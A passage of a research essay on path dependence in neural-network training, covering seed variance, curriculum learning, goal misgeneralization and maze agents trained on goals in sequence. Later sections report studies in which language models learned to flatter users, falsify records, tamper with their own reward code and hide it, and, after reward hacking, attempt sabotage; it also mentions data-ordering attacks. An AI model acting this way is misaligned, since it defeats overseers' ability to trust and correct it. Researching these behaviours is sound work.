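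Testing in more mazes can't replace training more agents. If the researchers trained one agent per order and tested each in 10,000 mazes, the gap would be about 29 standard errors, counting only chance variation from the choice of test mazes. But that would show only that these two agents differ, and two agents trained in the same order might differ as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model repeatedly, changing only the seed. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that the usual error bars reflect.

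Testing in too few mazes causes the opposite problem. If an agent picks red half the time, its score over 100 mazes will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 5-point spread between runs may therefore mean that the agents are practically identical. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this chance variation from real differences between runs for the language model BERT, which the researchers fine-tuned 1,000 times in each of two sizes. The smaller version's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but the estimate for real differences was only 0.21. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real.

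An average can also hide differences between agents. The AB group would average 70% if every agent picked red 70% of the time, or if seven agents always picked red and three never did. In the second case, order has probably changed the odds of an agent ending up in one cluster or the other, and a plot of the individual runs would show the two clusters.

A spread of 25 points makes an order effect hard to detect, but it also shows that a change as small as a different seed can greatly alter the result. If training is highly path dependent, chance differences may well hide the effect of the order under study, so a null result from a few noisy runs is poor evidence of low path dependence.

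### Does the gap last?

In the less noisy case, the researchers could give all the agents the same further training, with A and B mixed together in the same shuffled order, and measure the gap at intervals. The table shows two possible results, assuming that the part of the gap that can fade halves every million steps. In one, the whole gap fades, and in the other, 10 points of it are permanent.

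| Further common training | Passing effect | Partly lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 20 points |
| 1 million steps | 10 | 15 |
| 2 million steps | 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 million steps | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| 8 million steps | 0.1 | 10.0 |

After one million steps the curves are 5 points apart, which is only about two standard errors. After four million they are more than 9 points apart, enough to tell them apart with ten runs per order. But a gap that halved every 50 million steps would still be almost 18 points after eight million, so it would look permanent. Researchers can therefore claim only that a gap lasted through the amount of common training they gave, and they should report that amount relative to the length of the original stages.

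A gap can also persist for uninteresting reasons. If the learning rate has already dropped almost to zero, the weights barely move, so any difference will persist. The gap will also persist if the common training never affects the preference in question, as in some of the toy examples.

Some changes in language models reverse very easily. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the bad behaviour almost immediately. The researchers then removed a superficial difference from the data while keeping its meaning, and could still push models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Behaviour like this depends mostly on the latest training data, so a test straight after the last stage would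 find a large order effect that a little further training on the same data for all models could remove.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen reported the BERT result that Hubinger cited as evidence for high path dependence. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

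On new examples of the usual kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used a diagnostic set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. One group of questions swaps subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, where guessing would score about 50%.

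But on similar questions with passive sentences, all 100 copies scored between 0% and 4%, so the same mistake appeared in every run. Scores varied dramatically in only one of the diagnostic set's six main categories. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many equally good minima, so small random differences determine which one the model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this, which found that the copies that relied on word overlap and those that used grammar lay in separate basins of the loss.

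This is strong evidence that tiny differences in training can change how a model generalises. It is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the initial weights of the final layer also varied, and the copies were not given the same further training to test whether the differences would last.

### Agents that differ only in their seed

The closest equivalent for goals is *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023). They repeated the yellow-line experiment of Langosco and colleagues in a small maze where training an agent took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, and most still navigated the maze well. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps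 on average, compared with 96 for random movement.

Some agents appeared to pursue a shape and others a colour, but further tests suggested that much of the apparent preference for shape came from which colour channel the agent had happened to use to find its target. The agent receives the picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one. An agent's choice between a red line and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Without tests across several pairs of objects, the researchers would have misidentified the learned goal.

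They also measured how often agents hit an object by accident. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, agents ran over the object about 20% of the time on their way to the line, so picking an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference. In a maze like this, the 70% in the hypothetical experiment would show a stronger preference than it sounds.

In a larger set of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If that is the true rate, a study of 100 agents would have an 18% chance of including such a case. The seed set both the initial weights and the mazes each agent trained in. The study therefore shows how much goals can vary between nominally identical runs, but not how much of that variation came from training order.

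### Separating the shuffle from the initial weights

Researchers can isolate the effect of the shuffle by keeping the initial weights fixed and changing only the order of the data. A crossed design combines every set of initial weights with every order. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues used this design to fine-tune BERT on four language tasks. For three of the tasks, they combined 25 sets of initial weights for the final layer with 25 data orders. For the fourth, they used 15 of each, which brought the total to 2,100 runs.

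On one small task, accuracy across all 625 runs had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The standard deviation was 6.6 points when only the data order varied and 6.7 when only the initial weights varied. If data order and initial weights had contributed equally and independently, each alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Either almost any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation, or the result depends on particular combinations of initial weights and data order.

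Dodge and colleagues also found that the best data order on each task did significantly better than the worst. This is weak evidence on the three smaller tasks, because the most different of 300 pairs of orders will often differ that much by chance. On the largest task, chance is an unlikely explanation, with a p-value of about 1 in 77,000. But these were ordinary validation scores, and some runs on the smaller tasks failed to learn at all, so much of the variation was in skill.

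Recent studies also find the two sources about equally important. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained five language models with both sources varying, five with only the initial weights varying and five with only the data order varying. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072, respectively. This variation in loss is tiny, but out-of-distribution behaviour can vary much more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing either source alone could alter out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 points in the most extreme cases, and that the two had similar effects overall.

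Researchers can easily get such a design wrong without noticing. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all three runs trained on the data in the same order. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only "three seeds" would probably assume that the order had varied too.

### Seeds in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that models would vary even more if researchers repeated the pretraining too. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The networks differed only in initial weights and data order. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between cities. The cities in each fine-tuning question came either all from the Americas or all from the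 rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. In a grid of seven pretrained networks and fourteen fine-tuning seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. That share is inflated because the researchers chose the seven networks to cover the whole range of results. A repeat with 43 randomly chosen networks gave 73.6%, which is a better estimate.

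They also trained networks with every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders. The best of the ten original networks scored 0.41. Its initial weights averaged only 0.15 with the other data orders, so changing the order alone was enough to lose the advantage. Its data order averaged 0.18 with the other initial weights. Because they trained each combination only once, they couldn't measure how much scores vary between exact repeats.

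*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* left open whether, when training gives different results in different runs, those results can be predicted partway through. In these networks they could. Yang and Park fine-tuned each network from the point where it first reached a particular loss, and the results had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the fully pretrained versions. This looks a good deal like high path dependence, but the networks differed in their skill at answering mixed questions, not in which goals they preferred. The fine-tuning they shared was also only about 5% as long as pretraining, so it was not a demanding test of whether the differences last.

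Larger language models look more stable, at least by coarser measures. PolyPythia is a public collection of language models pretrained several times with different seeds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks how much different kinds of text contributed to these models during training. The pattern was broadly the same across seeds, apart from one run that had gone wrong, and data order seemed to matter somewhat more than initial weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also cites work showing that language models can retain a detectable trace of their training seed. Such a trace need not affect what a model does in any way that matters.

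### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

Seed variation also affects findings about harmful behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 showed emergent misalignment with both seeds. Three showed it with one seed, and seven with neither.

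Those three models do not necessarily behave differently from seed to seed. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B became less aligned by 0.99 points with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. Only the second result was statistically significant, but the difference between them may be noise. Even DeepSeek-V3.1, which was clearly misaligned on both seeds, varied from 3.06 to 4.42. Two seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, but a study with only one might report that Llama shows the effect or that it doesn't, depending on the seed.

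Many studies use only one random seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen datasets with one fine-tuning seed for each combination, and notes that its error bars therefore miss variation between runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study biases in language models, explains that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

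*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by contrast, found that different learning schedules did not lead to meaningfully different end states, and that the differences between runs were small once the evaluation was large enough. How well a model had fitted its training data seemed to matter much more than the schedule. The researchers add that the runs may still have reached different minima that all produce misalignment.

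### Agreement between seeds is not enough

If 100 seeds all produce agents with the same goal, this shows only that other outcomes are uncommon under ordinary randomness, not that training has low path dependence. If another outcome occurred in 3% of runs, 100 runs would still miss it about 5% of the time. If it occurred once in a quadrillion runs, no realistic seed study would find it, but a simple deliberate intervention might produce it every time.

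For example, the model with a single weight has two valleys, one near 1 and one near −1. If the random starting values always lie between 0.2 and 1.5, every run will end near 1, however many seeds the researchers try. But if a developer sets the weight to −0.5 once early in training, the weight will move to near −1 and stay there. In a real network, the equivalent might be a penalty on large weights that applies only for the first hundred steps.

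Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that deliberately choosing the order of training data, without changing the data itself, can produce outcomes that ordinary shuffling does not.

In another example, Yang and Park pretrained some networks without any statement relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. In 30 fine-tuning runs, none of these networks beat the baseline of 0.205 on the mixed questions. Adding the missing statements after pretraining didn't help in any of 25 runs. But when the researchers trained such a network to match the internal activity of one that had seen both kinds of city together, and then fine-tuned it, accuracy rose well above chance. Varying the seed therefore doesn't reveal everything a network can become. The intervention was substantial, though, so the result doesn't show that a small one would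 be enough.

One reply is that if practically every run ends in the same place, the process is not path dependent in any useful sense, even if somebody could force it elsewhere. This is partly a disagreement about words. The definition of high path dependence allows deliberate changes if they are small by some measure fixed in advance, such as the number of steps affected or examples moved, and a change can be small even if it is unlikely to happen by chance. Still, a developer who wants to know whether repeating a recipe will give the same model should compare runs with different seeds. Developers who want to steer a model early in training, or fear that somebody else will, need to know about the effects of deliberate interventions.

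### What would count against high path dependence

A good case against high path dependence would need to show that models agree on choices that training left open, since the copies of BERT differed greatly despite scoring nearly the same on ordinary tests. The agreement would have to hold across many runs, with initial weights and data order varied separately. The effects of small deliberate interventions, including data orders chosen to cause trouble, would also have to fade. The case would be stronger if agents trained on whole stages in opposite orders converged under common training and made the same choices as the interleaved control.

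Even that would not be a complete proof. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argued that nobody has conclusive evidence of low path dependence for any existing training process, because that would require showing that two models are essentially equivalent on nearly all inputs. A single pair of runs that differ clearly and lastingly can establish the opposite. The published examples may therefore make training look more path dependent than it usually is.

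As that commenter expected, the answer can also depend on the training process. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used statistics of the weights to map the course of training over 40 seeds per task. Standard image classifiers all followed the same path. Small networks learning modular addition took several paths, and the average time to generalise ranged from about 1,800 to 5,500 epochs (passes through the data) depending on the path, but all the networks reached a low loss in the same final state. When the researchers removed two standard stabilising components from the image classifier, its training also split into a fast path and a slow one.

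## Curricula in reinforcement learning

Suppose an agent must push a box across a large room and earns a reward only when the box reaches a marked square. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so it may never earn the reward. Its developers can start the box one step from the square, then two, then three, until the agent can push it across the whole room. A deliberate sequence like this is called a curriculum. Researchers nearly always judge curricula by how well the agent does the task afterwards, which shows little about what the agent would pursue in a situation where training left the choice open.

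### How a curriculum is built

*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a curriculum as an ordered list of source tasks. Each source task is an altered version of the target task, which is the task the developers care about. It may have different starting positions, for example, or different rules for how objects move. The agent trains on each source task until its policy is the best one for that task, then starts the next task with that policy.

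Many recent systems build the list of training tasks automatically. They need a numerical description of the possible tasks, to generate new ones, and a way to score how useful each task would be to the agent at that moment. The agent's progress then determines the order, so two agents using the same system can train on different tasks.

### What researchers measure

Suppose two agents both finish with a success rate of 90%, but one first passes 75% after a million steps and the other after ten million. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the final score, the time to threshold (here, the number of steps needed to pass 75%), and the area under the learning curve. The area adds up the scores over all of training, so early progress raises it.

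Recent work on curricula measures how quickly agents learn. *ACDC* (2026) reports that a simulated robot hand reached a set success rate in 5 epochs with its curriculum, compared with 35 for the best rival method. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) compares methods by how soon the agent reaches a return of 0.75 on the target task.

Researchers who train agents on several tasks in a row also measure transfer. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on how fast or how well the agent learns later ones. Backward transfer is the change in the agent's performance on an earlier task between when it first learned that task and the end of training. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both among the field's standard measures, which also cover performance, retention and resource use. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning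 in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on transfer between agents, states that the usual metrics are "generally defined on the reward".

As with the CoinRun agent, none of these measures can distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward in training. The curriculum literature therefore has a lot of evidence about how training affects competence, but little about how it affects goals.

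### When a curriculum decides whether the agent learns at all

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why curricula sometimes help enormously and sometimes hardly at all. In its mathematical model, an agent picks one number per episode and earns more the closer that number is to a target. A dense reward falls off steadily with distance, so the agent can learn from every attempt which direction is better, while a sparse reward is almost zero outside a narrow band around the target.

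Starting farther from the target can slow learning much more when the reward is sparse than when it is dense. In the simplest version of the model, the target never moves. According to the researchers' formulas for this version, an agent that starts six band-widths from the target takes about 20% longer to get within a tenth of a width than one that starts three away, if the reward is dense. If the reward is sparse, it takes more than 100,000 times as long. A curriculum that widens the band at first and narrows it as the agent improves avoids most of this delay.

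When the model also penalizes effort, doing nothing can become a second stable solution, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting. An agent that starts near it stays there, because a small change in either direction takes effort and brings no visible reward. Strong random exploration removes this trap by merging the two solutions into one partway to the target. A good schedule therefore starts with wide exploration and reduces it once the agent has moved far enough. If exploration falls too early, the agent still quits.

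This resembles the two-valley model with a single weight, because a temporary condition early in training determines where the agent ends up. But the schedule changes how much the agent explores, so agents on different schedules train on different data, not just the same data in a different order. An agent that quits has also missed a reward that training offered, which is a failure of competence.

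### The primacy bias

Early training can also do harm, because deep agents tend to overfit their first experiences in a way that damages later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this tendency the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on samples from it. The oldest experiences stay in the buffer longest, so the agent trains on them most often.

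To see how bad this could get, the researchers trained agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. One agent trained normally, with one update to its networks per step. Another collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally. After almost a million further steps, the second agent had still not recovered.

A second experiment tested whether the damaged agent was failing because it collected useless data. It used an agent that made nine updates per step and performed poorly. The researchers gave this agent's replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. So the data were good enough to learn from, but the first agent's networks could no longer make use of them.

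The remedy was to periodically reset some or all layers of the agent's networks while keeping the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games, this raised one algorithm's average score over the middle half of results from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated control tasks, the same average rose from 501 to 656 for a second algorithm and from 569 to 762 for a third. The margins of error overlap for the second algorithm but not the third. Some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, showed no major benefit.

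Later work disputes this explanation. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) examined the early stage of training that was thought to cause the damage and found that the agent's estimates of future reward had grown far too large, an old problem called value divergence. They found that limiting the size of the network's internal features let agents learn with many updates per step and without resets, and concluded that overfitting to early data was at most part of the cause. Nikishin and colleagues had already seen runs in which the estimates diverged and a reset let the agent recover.

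On either account, the four-legged robot's failure is not strictly an order effect, because the damaged agent received 100,000 more updates than the normal one. A test of order would give both agents those extra updates on the same 100 steps, one at the start of training and the other near the end. The experiments in these studies also measured only reward, and none offered the agents a choice between two goals.

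Resetting the weights would not necessarily remove a learned goal either, because the buffer would still contain the agent's earlier experience. If an agent had spent most of its training visiting red objects, its buffer would consist mostly of those visits, and a network relearning from it might come to favour red again.

### A second task that overwrites the first

Li and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. They use abstract variables, but the example is easier to follow as a game with a light and a door.

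In each episode, the agent sees a light that is on (1) or off (0) and makes a first choice, 0 or 1. It earns 0.5 if its choice is the opposite of the light. It then sees whether a door is open but can no longer see the light, and makes a second choice. It earns 1 if the door is open and this second choice matches the light. In the target task, the light is on in 10% of episodes, and the door is open half the time whatever the agent does.

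The best policy is to choose the opposite of the light first and then always choose 0, since the light is usually off. The first choice earns 0.5. The second earns 1 when the door is open and the light is off, which adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, for a total of 0.95.

The first source task changes only the light, which is now on in 90% of episodes. The agent correctly learns to make its first choice the opposite of the light, but it also learns to make its second choice 1, because the light is usually on. In the target task, this second choice is right only 10% of the time, so the agent earns 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

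In the second source task, the light is back to 10%, but the door now opens exactly when the first choice was 0. The agent can earn at most 0.6 if it keeps choosing the opposite of the light. If it always chooses 0, it gives up most of the first reward, but the door is always open and the second choice of 0 is right 90% of the time, so it earns 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. It therefore learns the correct second choice but unlearns the correct first one. Back in the target task, the door again does not depend on the agent's choice, and the agent earns 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, less than it earned before the second source task.

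| Training | First choice | Second choice | Reward in the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only | Opposite of the light | 1 | 0.55 |
| Task 1, then task 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Task 2, then task 1 | Opposite of the light | 1 | 0.55 |
| Best possible | Opposite of the light | 0 | 0.95 |

Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because the first task, which now comes later, overwrites the correct second choice. Alternating between the two tasks also fails if the agent learns each one fully before moving on, as Li and colleagues point out. An equal mixture of the two would not help either, because the policy that earns the most on the mixture is the one learned from the first task. That policy again earns 0.55 in the target task.

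This is an order effect, since the two sequences contain the same tasks and end in different policies. It comes only from which task is trained last, because each stage runs until the agent has found the best policy for the current task. The earlier stage therefore does not affect the agent's choice in either sequence.

Li and colleagues prove that a curriculum avoids overwriting if every source task teaches correct choices and each later task covers all the choices that the earlier ones taught. The proof applies to tasks in which the agent's current observation contains everything relevant about the past. One way to meet the requirement is to work backwards, starting with episodes that begin near the end of the task and gradually moving the starting point earlier, much as in the box-pushing curriculum.

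They also show that a single badly chosen source task can do damage wherever it comes in the order. In one of their games, a hidden variable determines both the colour of a box and whether pushing it to its destination earns or loses 10 points. Normally, a quarter of boxes are yellow, and only those earn points. A curriculum program may make every box yellow to simplify the task. The hidden variable still determines the reward, so pushing a yellow box now loses 5 points on average, and the agent learns never to push. Four existing curriculum programs failed on this game, and all four succeeded once the researchers stopped them from changing the colour but still let them choose the order of tasks.

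### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did test which goal their agents had learned, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built three grid mazes in which a simulated mouse can earn reward by pursuing the intended goal, but pursuing an unintended proxy goal usually leads to much the same behaviour. The two goals call for different behaviour only in what the researchers call distinguishing levels. They varied the share of these levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

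| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training taught the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Ordinary training here draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. At shares below those in the table, agents performed well on the usual levels but mostly followed the proxy goal in the test. They reached the corner or the dish competently, so lack of skill did not cause their low reward.

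The alternative is to choose levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. For an agent that always runs to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't. A program that selects high-regret levels will therefore give this agent more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere, until running to the corner no longer earns a good return.

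The researchers prove two theorems about this, both allowing for real training stopping a little short of the best policy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of training, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average return. Ignoring the intended goal in those levels lowers the average return by at most 0.001, so a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere can still be within 0.01 of the best. The first theorem guarantees that such a policy exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the permitted shortfall from the best average return, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

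The second theorem concerns minimax regret, which means making the agent's regret as small as possible on whatever mixture of levels is worst for it. If training gets within 0.01 of the best achievable result by this standard, the agent will be within 0.01 of the best possible return on any mixture of levels in the same environment. This holds because the program choosing the levels could have picked any mixture on which the agent fell further short. The guarantee covers every policy that meets the standard, however training reached it. It assumes that the developers can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there.

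Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two practical versions. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, and the other also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with either version learned the intended goal with only 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. The editing version did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, computed by solving each maze. Agents trained this way learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

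Developers usually can't compute the exact regret of a complicated task. A more practical estimate compares the agent's current return with the highest return it has achieved in that level. This estimate failed badly with keys and chests, where the editing version did worse than ordinary training. High returns in distinguishing levels were hard to reach by luck, so the estimate of how much better the agent could do was probably too low.

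Choosing levels only because the agent does badly in them also failed. In the corner maze, this method filled most of its store with levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can earn any reward in such levels, so the agents learned nothing from them and performed poorly even on the usual levels.

The salience of a feature can also affect the learned goal, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule would suggest. In the dish maze, the researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy goal.

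### How often and when

These results show that a curriculum can change which goal an agent learns, but they don't show that the order of training causes the change. Choosing levels by regret changes both when distinguishing levels appear and how often. The researchers measured the frequency and found that, except in the failed case with keys and chests, the programs picked distinguishing levels far more often than their share of the original mixture. An agent that saw distinguishing levels that often from the start, in random order, might well have learned the same goal.

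A simple control could separate the effect of how often the levels appeared from the effect of when they appeared. It would involve recording every level that the program chose, shuffling the list, and training a new agent on it. If the new agent also went for the cheese, the frequency of the levels would be enough to explain the result, but if it went to the corner, the timing would matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report no such control.

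They did run ordinary training for longer in the dish maze, which gives some indirect evidence. An agent trained for 200 million steps with 1% distinguishing levels, which was enough to teach the intended goal, spends roughly 2 million steps in those levels if both kinds of level last about equally long. With 0.1%, it spends only about 200,000 steps there, but extending training to 1.5 billion steps raises the total to 1.5 million, and these agents gradually stopped following the proxy goal. With smaller shares, even the longest runs gave at most 150,000 steps in these levels, which was not enough. This is roughly what we would expect if the amount of practice in distinguishing levels were the main cause. But the comparison is rough, uses only three seeds, and can't rule out an additional effect of timing.

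### A curriculum of exploitable tasks

The best-known curriculum experiment on a language model's tendency to misbehave has a similar gap. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on a series of tasks that rewarded dishonest or manipulative behaviour more than honest work. The first tasks rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear, and later ones rewarded tampering with records to make unfinished work look complete. The final test, which was not part of training, gave the assistant a chance to change the code that calculated its own reward.

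After the full curriculum, a model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those cases it also took steps that would have hidden the tampering. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. At the same rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is not due to chance variation between trials. Models that had completed more of the curriculum also exploited the remaining tasks more often. Retraining a model not to exploit the early tasks reduced its reward tampering but did not eliminate it.

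The comparison between partial and full curricula shows that earlier training affects later behavior, but it doesn't show that the order of the tasks matters. A model that has completed more of the curriculum has also had more training in exploiting tasks, and on more serious examples, so the comparison can't establish that small misdeeds led step by step to larger ones. To test the order, the researchers would need to train some models on the same tasks from worst to mildest and others on all of them mixed together, then compare how often each model tampered with its reward.

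Later work suggests that exploits can spread into wider misbehaviour without gradual escalation. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious requests in unrelated tests, although it had not first been trained on a series of milder tasks. The spread was much weaker when the training instructions told the model that exploiting the task was acceptable. The cheating was the same, so what the model learned from it depended on the context in which it was rewarded.

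## Maze agents trained on two goals in sequence

Unlike those curriculum experiments, Brown and Young's maze study trained agents on the same two goals in opposite orders and then offered them a choice that training had not settled. It did this for many pairs of goals. The agents are small and the mazes are simple, so the researchers could test each agent's preferences far more thoroughly than anyone could with a large system.

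### The mazes and the agents

Each maze is an 8×8 grid of cells. A program turns each cell into a wall with probability 0.2, discards any maze with unreachable open cells, and puts the agent and the goal object in random open cells. The agent sees the maze as a 128×128-pixel image. Each object is only 16 pixels wide, so its shape is coarse.

The 12 possible training goals combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests add green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gives 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 episodes, or 27,600 episodes in all.

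Brown and Young trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each agent's network had 4.8 million weights, and each training stage lasted three million steps. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained on one goal or on two in sequence, with no other object in the maze. The rest also encountered distractors during training, which were objects placed in the maze with the goal. The findings about preferences below come from the 108 agents without distractors, while the mathematical model covers all 298.

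### From choices to preference scores

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If V_A and V_B are the scores of two objects, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

The researchers included timeouts by treating "neither" as a third competitor with its score fixed at zero. Suppose an agent reaches a blue cross in 60 of 100 episodes, a black diamond in 20, and neither in 20. The cross beats both the diamond and "neither" by three to one, and the diamond ties with "neither". Odds of three to one correspond to a 191-point difference, so the cross scores 191 and the diamond 0. In practice, one set of scores has to fit all 276 pairs, and it may fit some of them badly.

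The score of a feature, such as red, is the average score of the objects that have it. Most objects had negative scores, meaning that agents ran out of time more often than they went to them. Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object.

These scores are useful only if an agent's choices are reasonably consistent. If it chooses crosses over diamonds, diamonds over rings and rings over crosses, no ranking can describe its choices. Brown and Young therefore computed each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the rates at which the agent chose the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time.

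So the agents mostly behaved as if they had a single ranking of objects, including objects they had never seen in training. Some of the errors are probably noise, because an agent with no preference between two objects will still show a gap of 10 points or more in over a third of such tests, and no score can predict its direction. The result does not show that the network calculates anything like a score, but the behavioural definition of a learned goal doesn't require it to.

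### What the agents preferred

An agent trained on a red cross could later choose objects by colour or by shape. The agent that Brown and Young trained only on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. The one trained only on a red diamond strongly preferred red and only weakly preferred diamonds. Averaged over all the agents with a single training stage, shape had more influence than colour. The cross had the most influence of any feature, and black had the least. The maze walls are also black, and agents trained on black objects followed the shape.

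This preference for shape is the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with their yellow gem and red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that earlier result to colour channels, because yellow uses two. Brown and Young used red, blue and green, which each use only one. They attribute their result to the type of network, since earlier work had found that similar networks classify images by shape. The preference for shape is therefore unlikely to hold across reinforcement learning in general.

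In the agents with two training stages, preferences from the first stage often survived the second. The agent mentioned earlier, for example, still favoured blue objects and diamonds after a later stage with a cross. To rule out the effect of extra practice, the researchers changed one feature of the first goal and kept everything else the same, for instance by comparing agents whose first goal was blue with agents whose first goal had the same shape in another colour. Features that appeared only in the first stage ended with much higher scores than they did in agents that had never trained on them, whether or not the two goals shared another feature. Because the comparison changed what the agents trained on and kept the order of the stages fixed, it shows history dependence rather than an order effect.

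When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross, although both spent three million steps on it. The two-stage agent's preference for red grew stronger instead. On average across the two-stage agents, the shared feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it would have if the first goal had shared nothing with the second.

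The learning curves suggest why. Performance often dropped sharply when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. But in some sequences there was no drop, because the agent already went to objects with a feature of the new goal. This is much like blocking, and Brown and Young also compare it to gradient starvation.

If early learning interferes with later learning like this, reversing the order of the stages should change the result. Brown and Young averaged over pairs of agents that had trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it was in the second goal than if it was in the first. When the goals shared no feature, order had no strong effect.

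This is a real order effect. The shape that came first had the advantage, so the agents weren't simply following whatever was rewarded last. The pairs with no common feature are also a rough check on chance. Random differences between runs would affect those pairs too, so they wouldn't obviously explain why the effect is strong only when the goals overlap.

### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

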